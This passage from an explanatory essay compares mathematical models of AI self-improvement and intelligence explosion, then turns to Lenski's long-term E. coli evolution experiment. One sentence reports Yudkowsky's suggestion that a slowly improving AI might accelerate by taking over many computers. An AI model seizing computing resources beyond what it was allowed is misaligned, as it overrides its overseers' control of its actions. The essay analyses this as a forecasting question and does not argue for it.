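Past data may not settle whether r exceeds 1. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that, in the conventional model, r exceeds 1 if the quality of algorithms has grown faster than the research inputs behind it. But the past inputs were mostly human, and the inference assumes that λ stays the same when the new researchers are copies of one AI system working in parallel. If copies tend to try the same things, λ could fall. With β at 0.5, a fall in λ from 0.6 to 0.45 would lower r from 1.2 to 0.9.

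### Gains that shrink at every step

Walsh's halving series is an argument of a different kind, since it contains no researchers and no equation for their speed. Believers in a singularity, he says, typically assume that each generation of AI is better than the last by a roughly constant multiple, whereas AI systems have usually brought easy gains at first and great difficulty afterwards. Written out, his series is

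1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 2

Yampolskiy replied that shrinking gains can still add up to infinity, as in the harmonic series:

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ...

The third and fourth terms together exceed 1/2, as do the next four, the next eight and so on, so the sum eventually passes any number. This refutes the claim that diminishing returns must lead to a limit. The series is less encouraging as a model of progress, because its sum needs 12,367 terms to pass 10. Yampolskiy also suggested that discoveries might get larger as the system improves, and judged it "just as possible" that returns would not diminish. He gave no reason for treating the two outcomes as equally likely, and he had written in an earlier paper that the easy improvements soon run out.

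Both series add up gains per step and leave out how long the steps take. If every step of the harmonic series takes a year, the system passes a level of 10 after about 12,000 years. If the first step takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the system goes to infinity within two years. The p = 1.1 path also depends on the length of the steps. If each step is one doubling, the percentage gain is the same at every step, as in exponential growth, and the path runs away only because the steps get shorter. An argument about runaway growth therefore needs to include how long each step takes as well as how large the gains are.

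If each step takes the same amount of time, we can compare the two series with the growth equation. Walsh's system moves towards 2 at a speed proportional to the distance remaining, so his example has a ceiling built in. The harmonic series grows like the logarithm of time, and Ord gives its equation as dA/dt = e^(−A), in which each extra unit of A cuts the speed by 63%. Jones's equation differs from both, because A grows as a power of time and passes every finite level, even with a fixed workforce and a large β. Ideas that get harder to find in Jones's sense do not by themselves create a ceiling, so Walsh's argument needs separate evidence that one exists.

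*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) presents an argument for an "intelligence fizzle" that has the same problem, though Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, expects the opposite outcome. Suppose an AI that invests w units of work in itself gains only the logarithm of w, and adds that gain to its next investment. Starting with 1,000 units of work, the gain is 6.908. Reinvesting it raises the figure to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. But the calculation keeps the original work fixed at 1,000 units. An AI that continued working would keep adding to that total, so its ability would rise with the logarithm of the time spent, very slowly but without limit.

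### Must a self-improving process flatline or blow up?

In the essay *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky argues that an AI's self-improvement will almost certainly either soon stop producing further improvements or accelerate extremely rapidly, which he calls going "FOOM". He starts with the example of a bond. An investor who spends the interest collects the same amount every year, while one who uses it to buy more bonds gets exponential growth. Until now, he argues, natural selection has improved brains and brains have improved technology, but the technology has not rewritten the brains. An AI that rewrites its own algorithms would add that missing feedback. Growth at a moderate pace would then require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he thinks unlikely.

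The growth equation supports part of this. Percentage growth stays constant forever only if p is exactly 1, and there is no obvious reason why it should be. But when p is slightly below 1, growth still never stops, and the p = 0.9 path rises a thousandfold in 14 years. The next table again uses k = 0.7.

| Growth exponent | Years to double | Years to grow 1,000-fold | Years to grow a millionfold |
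|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 87 | 2,900 |
| 0.9 | 1.03 | 14 | 43 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 9.9 | 20 |
| 1.1 | 0.96 | 7.1 | 10.7 |
| 1.5 | 0.84 | 2.8 | 2.9 |

Yudkowsky is right that the extremes are very far apart. Moving p from 0.5 to 1.5 cuts the time for a millionfold gain from almost three thousand years to less than three. For values between 0.9 and 1.1, however, a millionfold gain takes more than a decade but less than a working lifetime.

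In the comments on the essay, Phil Goetz asked how Yudkowsky could call the middle course unlikely when he also said that nobody could predict the trajectory mathematically. Yudkowsky replied that one can estimate the size of the keyhole an asteroid must pass through to hit the Earth, even without knowing where the asteroid will go. He then restated his claim more narrowly, saying that the AI will not happen to improve on a human timescale, because human timescales are a small part of what is possible.

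The range of p that gives growth on a human timescale depends on k. Suppose that a human timescale means a millionfold gain in 5 to 50 years. With k at 0.7, any p between about 0.88 and 1.28 qualifies. With k at 0.07, the range runs from about 1.28 to 3.9, so even strongly runaway growth would be slow enough for people to follow for years. Another reader also objected that the growth rate in Yudkowsky's equation could take any value and that no line separates fast from slow. To call the keyhole narrow, Yudkowsky would need to know roughly which values of k and p are likely, and the argument from closing the loop does not show this. Goetz added that people would do all the early work on the AI and build its parts, which would tie at least the first years to human speeds.

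Yudkowsky later set out the middle course as a separate position, which he called "intelligence combustion". The argument for it is that the world economy already consists of intelligent agents who reinvest their gains, and its growth has been roughly exponential for decades. He also described how people held a physical process very close to a threshold in the first artificial nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes until Enrico Fermi's team shut it down. Fermi reached that figure by pulling out a control rod a few inches at a time, so it did not depend on luck. An AI laboratory that deliberately limited its pace might likewise stay in a range that would be improbable by chance.

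The reactor's threshold differs from p = 1, though. A reaction with a constant multiplication factor above 1 grows exponentially, so its doubling time stays the same. A self-improving AI could pass the equivalent point, where each improvement leads to more than one further improvement, without its percentage growth rate ever rising.

Yudkowsky also suggested that a slowly improving AI might cross from one regime to the other by taking over many computers, much as adding uranium can make a reactor critical. In Jones's equation, more computers raise k but don't change p, so the regime would stay the same. But the practical danger would be almost as great. With λ = 0.6, a thousand times as many computers multiply k by 63, and the p = 0.9 path then makes its millionfold gain in eight months instead of 43 years.

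### Growth between exponential and singular

All these calculations assume that the speed of improvement is a power of A. Ord asks what happens if it is some other function, f(A). When the speed is f(A), climbing a small distance dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ to infinity gives

t* = ∫ dA/f(A)

If the total time is finite, A reaches infinity at that time, and growth is singular. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. The speed must also stay above zero at every level of A, because growth would stop at any level where the speed fell to zero. When the speed is a power of A, the total time is finite exactly when the exponent p is above 1, so every super-exponential path in that family is also singular.

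Ord's counterexample is dA/dt = A log A. The percentage growth rate is log A, which rises as A rises, so growth is super-exponential, but A stays finite at every date. If A starts at 2 and time is in years, it reaches 6.6 after one year, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and about 27 million billion after four. Squaring the logarithm, so that dA/dt = A(log A)², is enough to make growth singular, and A then goes to infinity after 1.4 years from the same starting value.

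An equation of this form could arise if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity grew with the logarithm of their total number, perhaps because they learned a little from each other's work. Ord accepts that the zone between exponential and singular growth is narrow in this kind of model, and that duplicated effort or harder problems could easily push a real process out of it. But the zone becomes much wider once the model accounts for the time each round of improvement takes.

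A laboratory could try to measure p by recording how much the speed of improvement rises when A rises by 1%. When A is one million, it would find an exponent of 1.07 for A log A and 1.14 for A(log A)². Both are above 1, but only the process with the squared logarithm reaches infinity in a finite time. A measured exponent below 1 would not rule out runaway growth either. If the exponent were 0.9 until A reached 1,000 and 1.1 above that, the percentage growth rate would fall for 14 years and then rise, and A would reach infinity in year 43.

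Ord concludes that returns measured over a finite range can neither confirm nor exclude singular growth without strong assumptions about the shape of f(A). He would still count a local exponent above 1 as some evidence for singular growth and one below 1 as some evidence against it. He also warns that a rising growth rate does not necessarily lead to a singularity. If monthly growth went from 10% to 20% to 30% and kept rising in the same way, A would grow super-exponentially but stay finite forever.

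For most practical purposes, the local exponent matters more than the behaviour at infinity. A firm or government planning for the next five years needs to know whether growth will speed up over the range that AI systems will cover in that time, and a local measurement is relevant to that question.

### Ceilings

No real process follows these equations forever. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* gives the example of smartphones, whose sales and capabilities grew explosively from 2010 until about 2015, when the market became saturated. An invasive species likewise spreads until it fills the available territory.

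A simple way to add a ceiling at a level K is to multiply the speed of improvement by (1 − A/K):

dA/dt = kA^p(1 − A/K)

While A is far below K, the bracket is close to 1 and the ceiling has almost no effect. As A approaches K, the bracket shrinks to zero and growth stops. With p equal to 1, this is the logistic equation, whose solution is an S-curve. Other values of p also produce S-curves, but with different steepness. If the ceiling is a million times the starting level and k is 0.7, A takes 23 years to rise from 10% to 90% of the ceiling when p is 0.9, six years when p is 1 and under two years when p is 1.1.

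Early data are of little use for estimating the ceiling. At 1% of K, growth is only 1% slower than it would be without a ceiling, and the yearly gains keep increasing until about halfway up. A good fit to an exponential or runaway curve is therefore compatible with a ceiling ten times or a billion times the present level.

How much the growth exponent matters depends on the height of the ceiling. Without a ceiling, the path with p at 0.9 takes 3.7 years to rise tenfold, and the path with p at 1.1 takes 2.9 years. If progress stopped near that point, few people would notice which path AI had followed. *Hard Takeoff* and Yampolskiy both treat physical limits as too remote to affect the forecast. They may be right about the laws of physics, but limits can also come from the task. Computers have solved checkers, for example, so more intelligence cannot improve on their play.

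Ord adds that even unlimited efficiency might leave an AI weak in some fields, because much recent progress has come from training on tasks whose answers a program can check, and many tasks can't be checked this way. In that case, the model's A could go to infinity while the AI's ability in those fields levelled off.

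## Mathematical models of bursts: when one breakthrough leads to the next

The growth equation treats progress as a smooth flow, but breakthroughs come one at a time. Suppose a laboratory makes its first breakthrough after 10 days, and each breakthrough raises its research speed by 10%. If each one also needs 8% more work than the last, the second takes 10 × 1.08/1.10 days, or about 9.8. Every wait is 1.8% shorter than the one before, and together they last

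10 / (1 − 1.08/1.10) = 550 days

Infinitely many breakthroughs fit into those 550 days, so the model produces runaway growth. If each breakthrough needs 10% more work than the last, the extra speed exactly offsets the extra difficulty and every wait lasts 10 days. If each needs 12% more, each wait is 1.8% longer than the last. The final column of the table gives the growth exponent p for each case.

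| Extra work per breakthrough | Time taken by the first 100 | Wait after 100 breakthroughs | Growth exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 462 days | 1.6 days | 1.19 |
| 10% | 1,000 days | 10 days | 1 |
| 12% | 2,783 days | 61 days | 0.81 |

After 100 breakthroughs, research in all three cases is about 13,800 times as fast as it was at the start. Even the 12% laboratory reaches that speed in under eight years.

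Real waits vary. Suppose the chance of a breakthrough is the same on every day of a wait, however long it has lasted. The waits then follow an exponential distribution, in which the standard deviation equals the average. If they are also independent, their variances add up to about 2,775, which gives the total wait a standard deviation of about 53 days. In 19 runs out of 20, the 8% laboratory would reach infinity between about day 450 and day 660. Chance affects the date but not whether the laboratory reaches infinity, because the total wait is still finite with probability 1 at 8% and infinite with probability 1 at 10% or 12%. This would hold even if each wait were multiplied by a random factor as erratic as the waits between records, whose average is infinite, though the date would then no longer have an average.

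Chance makes it harder to tell the laboratories apart. The first 20 breakthroughs take an average of 169 days at 8% and 239 days at 12%, with standard deviations of 38 and 54 days, so the 12% laboratory would finish its first 20 sooner about one time in seven. The 8% laboratory also has a 45% chance of waiting more than 30 days for at least one of its first 20, so a plateau three times the usual wait is not a sign that the acceleration has failed.

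### Cycle times that cannot reach zero

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord proves that growth in any such process is singular exactly when the cycle times have a finite sum and the gains have an infinite sum. Infinitely many rounds then happen before a fixed date and carry the technology past every level. If the cycle times have an infinite sum, only finitely many rounds happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. If the gains have a finite sum, the technology has a ceiling. All three laboratories meet the condition on gains because they add 10% every round, but only the 8% laboratory meets the condition on cycle times.

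Exceeding one condition by a wide margin does not make up for failing the other. To adapt an example of Ord's, suppose that round n takes 1/n years and multiplies the level A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A reaches a number with 620 digits after four rounds, which take just over two years. But A stays finite at every date, because the times form the harmonic series, which has no finite sum. Now suppose that round n takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. These times add up to about 100.6 years, and A goes to infinity by then, but it takes more than 60 years just to reach 100. Whether growth is singular is therefore a poor guide to how disruptive it would be within a human lifetime.

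Ord traces the idea of shrinking cycles to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI systems taking over the work of doubling computer speeds. Each doubling would then take half as long as the last, so speed would become infinite at a finite date. The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that slower than exponential improvement can lead to the same result. It does if the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, but not if it is only n times as fast. Ord points out that chip-making has needed more labour and capital for each successive doubling, and that producing a new generation of chips takes time however fast its designers think.

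A minimum cycle time rules out singular growth. Suppose the 8% laboratory needs at least a day to make each breakthrough, perhaps because every change needs an overnight test. The waits shrink as before until they reach one day, after 126 breakthroughs and about 495 days. From then on, research speed rises by 10% every day, which is exponential growth. On day 550, when its speed would otherwise have become infinite, the laboratory is working about 28 million times as fast as at the start. Its speed now doubles about every week, compared with every 73 days at first.

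This result depends on each round still bringing only a 10% gain. By the time the wait between breakthroughs falls to one day, the laboratory can do far more research in a day than one breakthrough requires. If it could pursue many improvements at once and install them all overnight, the daily gain would keep rising. Growth would then remain super-exponential, though finite at every date. A minimum cycle time stops the acceleration only if something also limits the gain per cycle.

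Ord thinks it very unlikely that cycle times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system might improve its scaffold, the software that organises its work on a task, within seconds. But better methods of pretraining, the long first stage of training a model, take months, and a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. He expects the fastest loops to run out of gains quickly if everything else stays the same, since rewriting the scaffold leaves the AI itself unchanged. He finds it plausible that progress would start as an exponential at human speed, accelerate as cycle times fall, settle into a much faster exponential, and then level off near a ceiling.

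### Chains of breakthroughs

A breakthrough can also lead to others without making research faster. For instance, a new kind of microscope might reveal two structures that nobody had thought to look for, and one of them might suggest a drug. Mathematicians model such chains as branching processes, in which each event triggers a random number of further events. The average of that number is called the reproduction number, R, as it is in epidemics. It is different from r, the returns to research.

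One breakthrough opens R others on average, those open R² more, and so on, so the expected length of the whole chain is

1 + R + R² + R³ + ... = 1/(1 − R)

for R below 1. At R = 0.5, the average chain has two breakthroughs, including the first, and at R = 0.9 it has 10. Above 1, the sum has no limit and the chain may never end.

Individual chains differ greatly from the average. Suppose the number of further breakthroughs each one leads to follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent chance events. At R = 0.9, 41% of chains end with the first breakthrough, while nearly 2% reach 100 or more. At R = 1.1, 82% of chains still die out eventually. A historian who finds 100 linked breakthroughs therefore can't conclude that R was above 1, since chains that long occasionally occur even in a process that cannot run away. Likewise, a breakthrough that led to no others is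 only weak evidence that R was below 1.

The branching model leaves out how long each generation of breakthroughs takes. If every generation takes the same time, a surviving chain with R above 1 grows exponentially, like the reaction in Fermi's reactor.

Mikhail Burtsev uses a reproduction number with a different meaning in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*:

R = χa/σ

Here a is how strongly better AI raises research productivity, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. The factor χ is the share of the potential gain that reaches the next system after testing, integration and deployment. Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale, where steady progress means exponential growth. An R of 1 in his model therefore matches a growth exponent of 1, and when R is above 1, the percentage growth rate rises.

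If every gain reaches the next round, the 8% laboratory has an R of ln 1.10/ln 1.08, or 1.24, which equals its returns to research. R falls to 1 at 10% extra work and to 0.84 at 12%. If only 80% of each gain reached the next round, the 8% laboratory's R would be 0.99 and its growth would no longer run away. Research that fails its tests or waits unused can therefore matter as much as ideas getting harder to find.

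A delay between making an improvement and using it limits how fast the feedback can build. Burtsev's model implies that the effect of a small extra gain can grow by at most a factor of R per cycle, however much computing power a laboratory has. With an R of 1.24 and a six-month cycle, the effect would take more than five years to grow tenfold.

Sharing results between laboratories can also push R above 1. If each of two laboratories has an R of 0.7 from its own work and gains another 0.4 from the other's, their combined R is 1.1. In one of Burtsev's simulations, three laboratories that exchange results freely accelerate together, although none could alone. Measuring feedback inside a single company could therefore miss an acceleration across the field.

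### How a burst ends

R can also fall as research proceeds. Burtsev assumes that a research paradigm, such as one broad design for AI systems, can raise capability only up to a frontier. As a system nears the frontier, problems get harder without limit, while the strength of the feedback stays bounded. R must therefore fall below 1 before the system reaches the frontier. The acceleration then ends, but the system keeps the capability it has gained.

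He illustrated this with simulations that start at 0, with the frontier at 1. He placed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across a chosen set of tasks, at 0.5 and artificial superintelligence (ASI), which performs far better on those tasks, at 0.8. Without feedback, AGI takes 24 years, a figure he chose to fit expert surveys.

| Feedback strength a | Highest R | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to ASI |
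|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

With a at 3, R is above 1 only while capability rises from about 0.11 to 0.30, well before AGI, yet AGI arrives in little more than half the time. With a at 15, R stays above 1 until capability reaches about 0.87, so the system passes both thresholds during a single burst. Even weak feedback, with a at 0.5, shortens the gap between AGI and ASI by 19 years, although R never comes close to 1. These dates are not forecasts, because Burtsev chose the feedback strengths to show different regimes and no direct measurements yet constrain them.

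A breakthrough that moves the frontier can start another burst. In the model with a at 15, a system at 0.9 has an R of about 0.75. If a new design moves the frontier from 1 to 1.2, R rises to about 2.25 and progress accelerates again. Repeated shifts of this kind could produce Kurzweil's succession of S-curves. But the model does not include the process that produces new designs, so it cannot predict when the next one will arrive.

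### Bottlenecks and growth spurts

A bottleneck can end a burst long before research reaches a frontier. Suppose that 5% of research time goes on something that no breakthrough can speed up, such as waiting for a physical experiment to finish. A project that took 100 days still needs 5 days for that part. If everything else becomes 10 times as fast, the project takes 14.5 days, a speed-up of 6.9 times. If everything else becomes 100 times as fast, the speed-up is 16.8 times, and however fast the rest becomes, it can never reach 20. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

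The effect is more severe if problems keep getting harder. In the 8% laboratory, 5% of the first wait is half a day. If that half-day stays fixed, it sets a minimum cycle time and growth ends up exponential. But if it grows by 8% with each breakthrough, as the rest of the work does, the waits shrink to 8.8 days over the first 16 breakthroughs and then lengthen, reaching 27 days after 50 breakthroughs and about three years after 100. A speed-up of less than 20 cannot keep pace with difficulty that rises without limit, so the laboratory has a brief burst instead of the runaway growth that seemed certain.

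*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) discusses several inputs that might play this role in AI research. If AI systems lack the judgement to choose which experiments are worth running, people may have to choose. Laboratories may also run short of computers for experiments or good data for training. How much each input limits progress depends on whether others can replace it. A laboratory short of human judgement could perhaps run more experiments instead, in which case the speed-up would have no fixed limit.

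The same model shows how unevenly distributed help produces what Cunningham and colleagues call growth spurts. Suppose that training an AI system takes two steps, and AI helps to improve only one of them. If the computing costs of the steps add up, overall efficiency A depends on the efficiencies of the two steps as follows:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Let the step that AI can improve cost 95 at first and the other step cost 5.

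| Efficiency of the improvable step | Total cost | Share of the cost still in that step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 95% |
| 10 | 14.5 | 66% |
| 100 | 5.95 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 5.1 | 2% |

The last column also shows how strongly the improvable step affects overall efficiency. At first, a 1% gain in that step raises overall efficiency by 0.95%, but after a thousandfold improvement, another 1% gain adds only 0.02%. The feedback therefore weakens even if AI keeps improving the step at the same rate. In McNerney and colleagues' model, engineers face the same problem when one lagging component comes to account for most of a product's cost, though the lag there comes from the product's design rather than from what AI can do.

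The step that AI improves may also have a low limit. A program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can at most double its efficiency, while other parts of training have improved by orders of magnitude.

Cunningham and colleagues' tentative calibration puts today's feedback below the self-sustaining level. They consider spurts likely because AI will probably be better at some parts of the work than others. They suggest that it may help most where checking a result takes few resources, as when a program has to produce the same answers with less computation, whereas testing a new network design takes many more. A spurt could resume if AI learned to improve the lagging step as well, so a stall alone wouldn't show that the acceleration was over.

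In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the skills that help improve algorithms can also accelerate while the broader skills that matter to the economy do not. Someone who watched only economic output might then miss a burst of progress inside the laboratories.

### Combining old ideas

In another family of models, each new idea adds to the raw material for later ones. The biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the term "adjacent possible" for everything that is one step away from what already exists. Suppose there are M objects, any group of two or more might combine into a new one, and a share α of the combinations succeeds at each step. If a share μ of the existing objects also disappears, the number at the next step is

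M(1 − μ) + α(2^M − M − 1)

The bracket counts all possible groups of two or more objects. In *The TAP equation* (2022), Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues work through the case in which every combination succeeds and nothing disappears. Two objects become 3 after one step, then 7, 127 and about 10^38.

When the success rate α is low, the explosion comes after a long plateau. Cortês and colleagues find that if α is one in 10,000 and nothing disappears, a process that starts with 2 objects takes about 7,800 steps to pass 10 billion, while one that starts with 10 takes only 20. Because future growth depends only on the current number of objects, the first process must spend more than 99% of its time getting from 2 to 10.

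This is because each new object can replace an existing one in any combination, which at least doubles the number of combinations and so at least halves the wait for the next object. By contrast, the 8% laboratory's waits shrink by only 1.8% at a time. Making larger combinations harder to achieve lengthens the plateau but does not prevent the explosion. The rate at which objects disappear matters little unless it is high enough to wipe out the whole collection.

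This process never reaches infinity, because each step adds a finite number of objects and takes the same amount of time. A continuous-time version does reach it. According to *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024), each additional starting object halves the time left before the singularity. One would expect this difference between the versions from Ord's theorem, since only the continuous one lets cycle times shrink to zero.

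Steady exponential growth can also give way to an explosion with almost no warning. Cortês and colleagues considered objects that mostly improve one at a time, as when a designer fixes a fault in last year's model, and only rarely combine. In their example, the number of objects grows by 1% per step for about 210 steps, until there are roughly 17 and combinations take over. They conclude that nobody could predict the date of the explosion from the curve before it was under way.

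This also makes the model hard to test. Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) used it to explain the Industrial Revolution, arguing that people had combined and modified earlier goods in the same way for at least 200,000 years, and that this very long period of slow change was certain to end in a sudden takeoff. But the length of the slow period is roughly inversely proportional to α, so the model can fit a takeoff in almost any century with a suitable α. The fit shows that combination could have produced the observed pattern, but not whether other causes mattered more.

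The model also has trouble explaining later growth. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* observes that output per person has grown at a remarkably steady rate for a hundred years, when a combinatorial explosion should have kept accelerating it. The economist Weitzman had already offered a solution in *Recombinant Growth* (1998). He compared research to an agricultural station that crosses existing plant varieties to get new ones. The number of possible crosses soon becomes enormous, but each takes effort to develop. He argued that the ultimate limit on growth is the capacity to turn possible ideas into usable ones. Progress accelerates while researchers can investigate every promising combination, and after that it depends on how much research society can afford.

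A simple case shows both phases. Suppose that only pairs of ideas can combine, and that one pair in 100 works. In a field with 50 ideas, a new idea forms 50 new pairs, which produce an average of 0.5 further ideas. R is therefore 0.5, and most chains soon end. The field grows slowly, relying on chance discoveries from outside. Once it has more than 100 ideas, each new one leads on average to more than one other, and a chain reaction can begin. But if researchers can test only 1,000 pairs a year, they will find about 10 new ideas a year, however many pairs remain untested. Annual growth then falls from 10% when the field has 100 ideas to 1% when it has 1,000.

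Cortês and colleagues suggest that the number of inventors might limit the later stages of the explosion, but they leave the equation for this limit to future work. Jones includes the same limit in his recipe model, as a constraint on the ability to process combinations.

Weitzman's limit is much weaker if new ideas also increase the capacity for research. To keep growing by 10% a year, the field with 1,000 ideas would have to test 10,000 pairs a year instead of 1,000. If its ideas had made testing more than 10 times as fast, for example by improving AI systems that do the testing, its growth rate would be higher than it was at 100 ideas, unless working pairs had become rare enough to cancel the extra speed.

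## Laboratory experiments on evolution and on neural network training

Biologists can rerun evolution with small organisms that breed quickly, whereas nobody can rerun the Industrial Revolution to check whether combining old goods made it inevitable. On 24 February 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski filled 12 flasks with a weak glucose solution and added *Escherichia coli* bacteria, all descended from one strain. Michigan State University's *Evolution in Action* covers the experiment up to its latest restart, in Michigan in September 2025. The 12 populations had reached 75,000 generations by the time Lenski wrote his retrospective, *Revisiting the Design of the Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Escherichia coli*.

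Every day a researcher moves 1% of each culture into fresh medium. The bacteria multiply a hundredfold before the glucose runs out, which takes about 6.6 doublings, so a year covers roughly 2,400 generations. Every 500 generations the laboratory freezes a sample of each population. The bacteria revive when thawed, so researchers can put descendants and their ancestor in one flask and let them compete. Fitness is the number of times the descendants double divided by the number of times the ancestor doubles. If the ancestor doubles five times and the descendants seven, their fitness is 1.4.

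This measure compares only strains that share a flask. *The stagnation paradox* notes that when each strain has its own flask, a fitter strain need not grow faster than its ancestor, and the evolved populations produce fewer but larger cells.

### Steps in the early generations

In *Punctuated Evolution Caused by Selection of Rare Beneficial Mutations*, Elena, Cooper and Lenski (1996) followed cell size in one population for 3,000 generations. The cells grew larger in spurts separated by long periods of little change, although the environment stayed constant. Their explanation was that cell size changed little until a rare beneficial mutation arose and spread to nearly every cell.

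The spread itself looks sudden. Suppose a mutation starts in one cell out of five million and gives its carriers 10% more doublings than other cells. It needs about 190 generations to reach a tenth of the population, and during that time average fitness hardly changes, so the population seems to be on a plateau. The mutation then goes from a tenth to nine-tenths of the population in about 60 generations.

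How jerky the record looks therefore depends on how often researchers take samples. Scientific American reported that critics raised this as an objection, thinking that less frequent sampling would have shown the gradual change biologists traditionally expect. The chart probably would have looked gradual, since samples 500 generations apart would miss most of the flat stretches, but the mutations would still have arrived one at a time. The palaeontologists in *Microbes Hint at a Mechanism Behind Punctuated Evolution* worried instead that a single asexual population may reveal little about the forces that create new species.

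### A power law or a ceiling

After 10,000 generations, the experiment seemed to be running out of improvements. *Dynamics of adaptation and diversification* (Lenski and Travisano, 1994) described rapid change for about 2,000 generations, after which fitness and cell size became nearly static. Later measurements showed that fitness was still rising, but much more slowly.

Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski (2013), in *Long-Term Dynamics of Adaptation in Asexual Populations*, compared two curves for average fitness w after t generations. One is a hyperbola, which levels off at about 1.70:

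w = 1 + 0.7007t/(t + 4,431)

The other is a power law, which has no upper limit:

w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.095

| Generation | Fitness on the hyperbola | Fitness on the power law |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| 20,000 | 1.57 | 1.55 |
| 50,000 | 1.64 | 1.70 |
| 60,000 | 1.65 | 1.72 |
| 1 million | 1.70 | 2.25 |

The curves barely differ for the first 20,000 generations. But when Wiser and colleagues fitted each curve to the early data alone and extended it, the hyperbola consistently underestimated later improvement, while the power law predicted it well.

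In *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015) then tested both curves on 10,000 generations that neither curve had been fitted to. The expected gains were tiny, so they ran more than 1,100 competitions, using a strain from generation 40,000 as the opponent to keep the contests close. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, the hyperbola predicted a fitness gain of 1.3% and the power law 3.9%. The nine populations they tested gained 5.1% on average, and all nine improved in both halves of the period. The gain was slightly larger in the second half, though chance could easily explain the difference.

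This is good evidence against a ceiling at 1.70. It is much weaker evidence against a ceiling at 3, because the power law predicts that reaching 3 would take about 20 million generations, or more than 8,000 years of daily transfers.

In *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, Fink and Manhart (2026) re-analysed the data to check whether the result depended on the definition of fitness. The original statistic uses the ancestor's doublings as its unit of time. They also tried one that uses the daily growth cycle, and the power law again fit better than the hyperbola. The margin was small. With the original statistic, the power law explained 70.1% of the variation and the hyperbola 68.2%, so the successful predictions are stronger evidence than the fit. They also showed that in other conceivable cases fitness could level off on one of these scales and keep rising on the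 other.

The strength of diminishing returns also depends on the scale used to measure fitness. On the curve of Wiser and colleagues, each doubling of the generations eventually raises fitness by about 7%, or 0.095 doublings. Fink and Manhart fitted a power law to the lead over the ancestor, w − 1, and found an exponent of 0.30, so each doubling of the generations raises the lead by 23%. Neither curve has a ceiling, but at a million generations Fink and Manhart's gives a fitness of about 2.8, compared with the 2.25 in the table from the curve of Wiser and colleagues.

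The slowdown is severe by any of these measures. The original power law corresponds to a growth exponent p of about −9.5, so a 10% rise in fitness cuts the speed of further improvement by roughly 60%.

### Why mutations help less in fitter strains

The usual explanation is diminishing-returns epistasis. Epistasis means that the effect of one mutation depends on which others are present, and in this form, a beneficial mutation helps less in a strain that is already fit. Khan and colleagues (2011) tested this in *Negative Epistasis Between Beneficial Mutations in an Evolving Bacterial Population* by building all 32 possible combinations of the first five beneficial mutations to spread through one of Lenski's populations. The mutations mostly gave smaller advantages in the fitter combinations.

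Other organisms show the same pattern. The review *Epistasis and evolution* lists yeast, viruses that infect bacteria, and strains that carry damaging mutations. It notes that among closely related strains, initial fitness is often the best predictor of how fast a population will adapt, with the least fit adapting fastest. For *Diminishing-returns epistasis among random beneficial mutations in a multicellular fungus* (2016), Schoustra, Hwang and colleagues collected 108 strains of a mould, each with one beneficial mutation, and crossed them in pairs. The combined benefit of two mutations tended to be smaller than their separate benefits would suggest, particularly when those benefits were large. *Mutational robustness changes during long-term adaptation in laboratory budding yeast populations* cites several studies that found exceptions, in which beneficial mutations reinforced each other.

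Beneficial mutations help less in fitter strains of bacteria, and harmful mutations do more damage. *Global epistasis emerges from a generic model of a complex trait* derives both patterns from a trait that depends on a large number of interacting genes. In this model, a fit strain owes its fitness to many favourable combinations of genes, and almost any change upsets some of them. If the bacteria were just getting close to a peak, where little remains to improve, that would explain the smaller benefits but not the greater damage.

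Besides epistasis, competition between lineages may contribute to the slowdown. Lineages with different beneficial mutations compete, and because the *E. coli* in these flasks do not exchange genes, a losing lineage's mutation disappears with it. This "clonal interference" wastes part of the search, much as duplicated effort does in research. In the dynamical model of Wiser and colleagues, the power law depends on both clonal interference and diminishing-returns epistasis.

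*An individual-based model for the Lenski experiment* (2015) offers a rival explanation that depends on the experiment's daily routine and does not require interactions between mutations. A mutation that adds 0.1 doublings per hour gives a 10% advantage to a strain that doubles once an hour, but less than 7% to one that doubles 1.5 times an hour. The faster strain also uses up the glucose sooner, so the advantage has fewer hours each day to build up.

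*The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) reports that nearly two-thirds of the fitness gain over 50,000 generations came in the first 5,000 (the fitted curves in the table put it nearer 55%). Models with and without epistasis can reproduce such a slowdown, so the fitness record alone cannot show whether epistasis caused it. Many of these models failed when they also had to match the number of mutations each population had accumulated. A two-part history remained consistent with the data, with strongly diminishing returns at first and then a steady supply of mutations whose typical benefit no longer shrank. If this is right, extrapolating from the early record would have been misleading.

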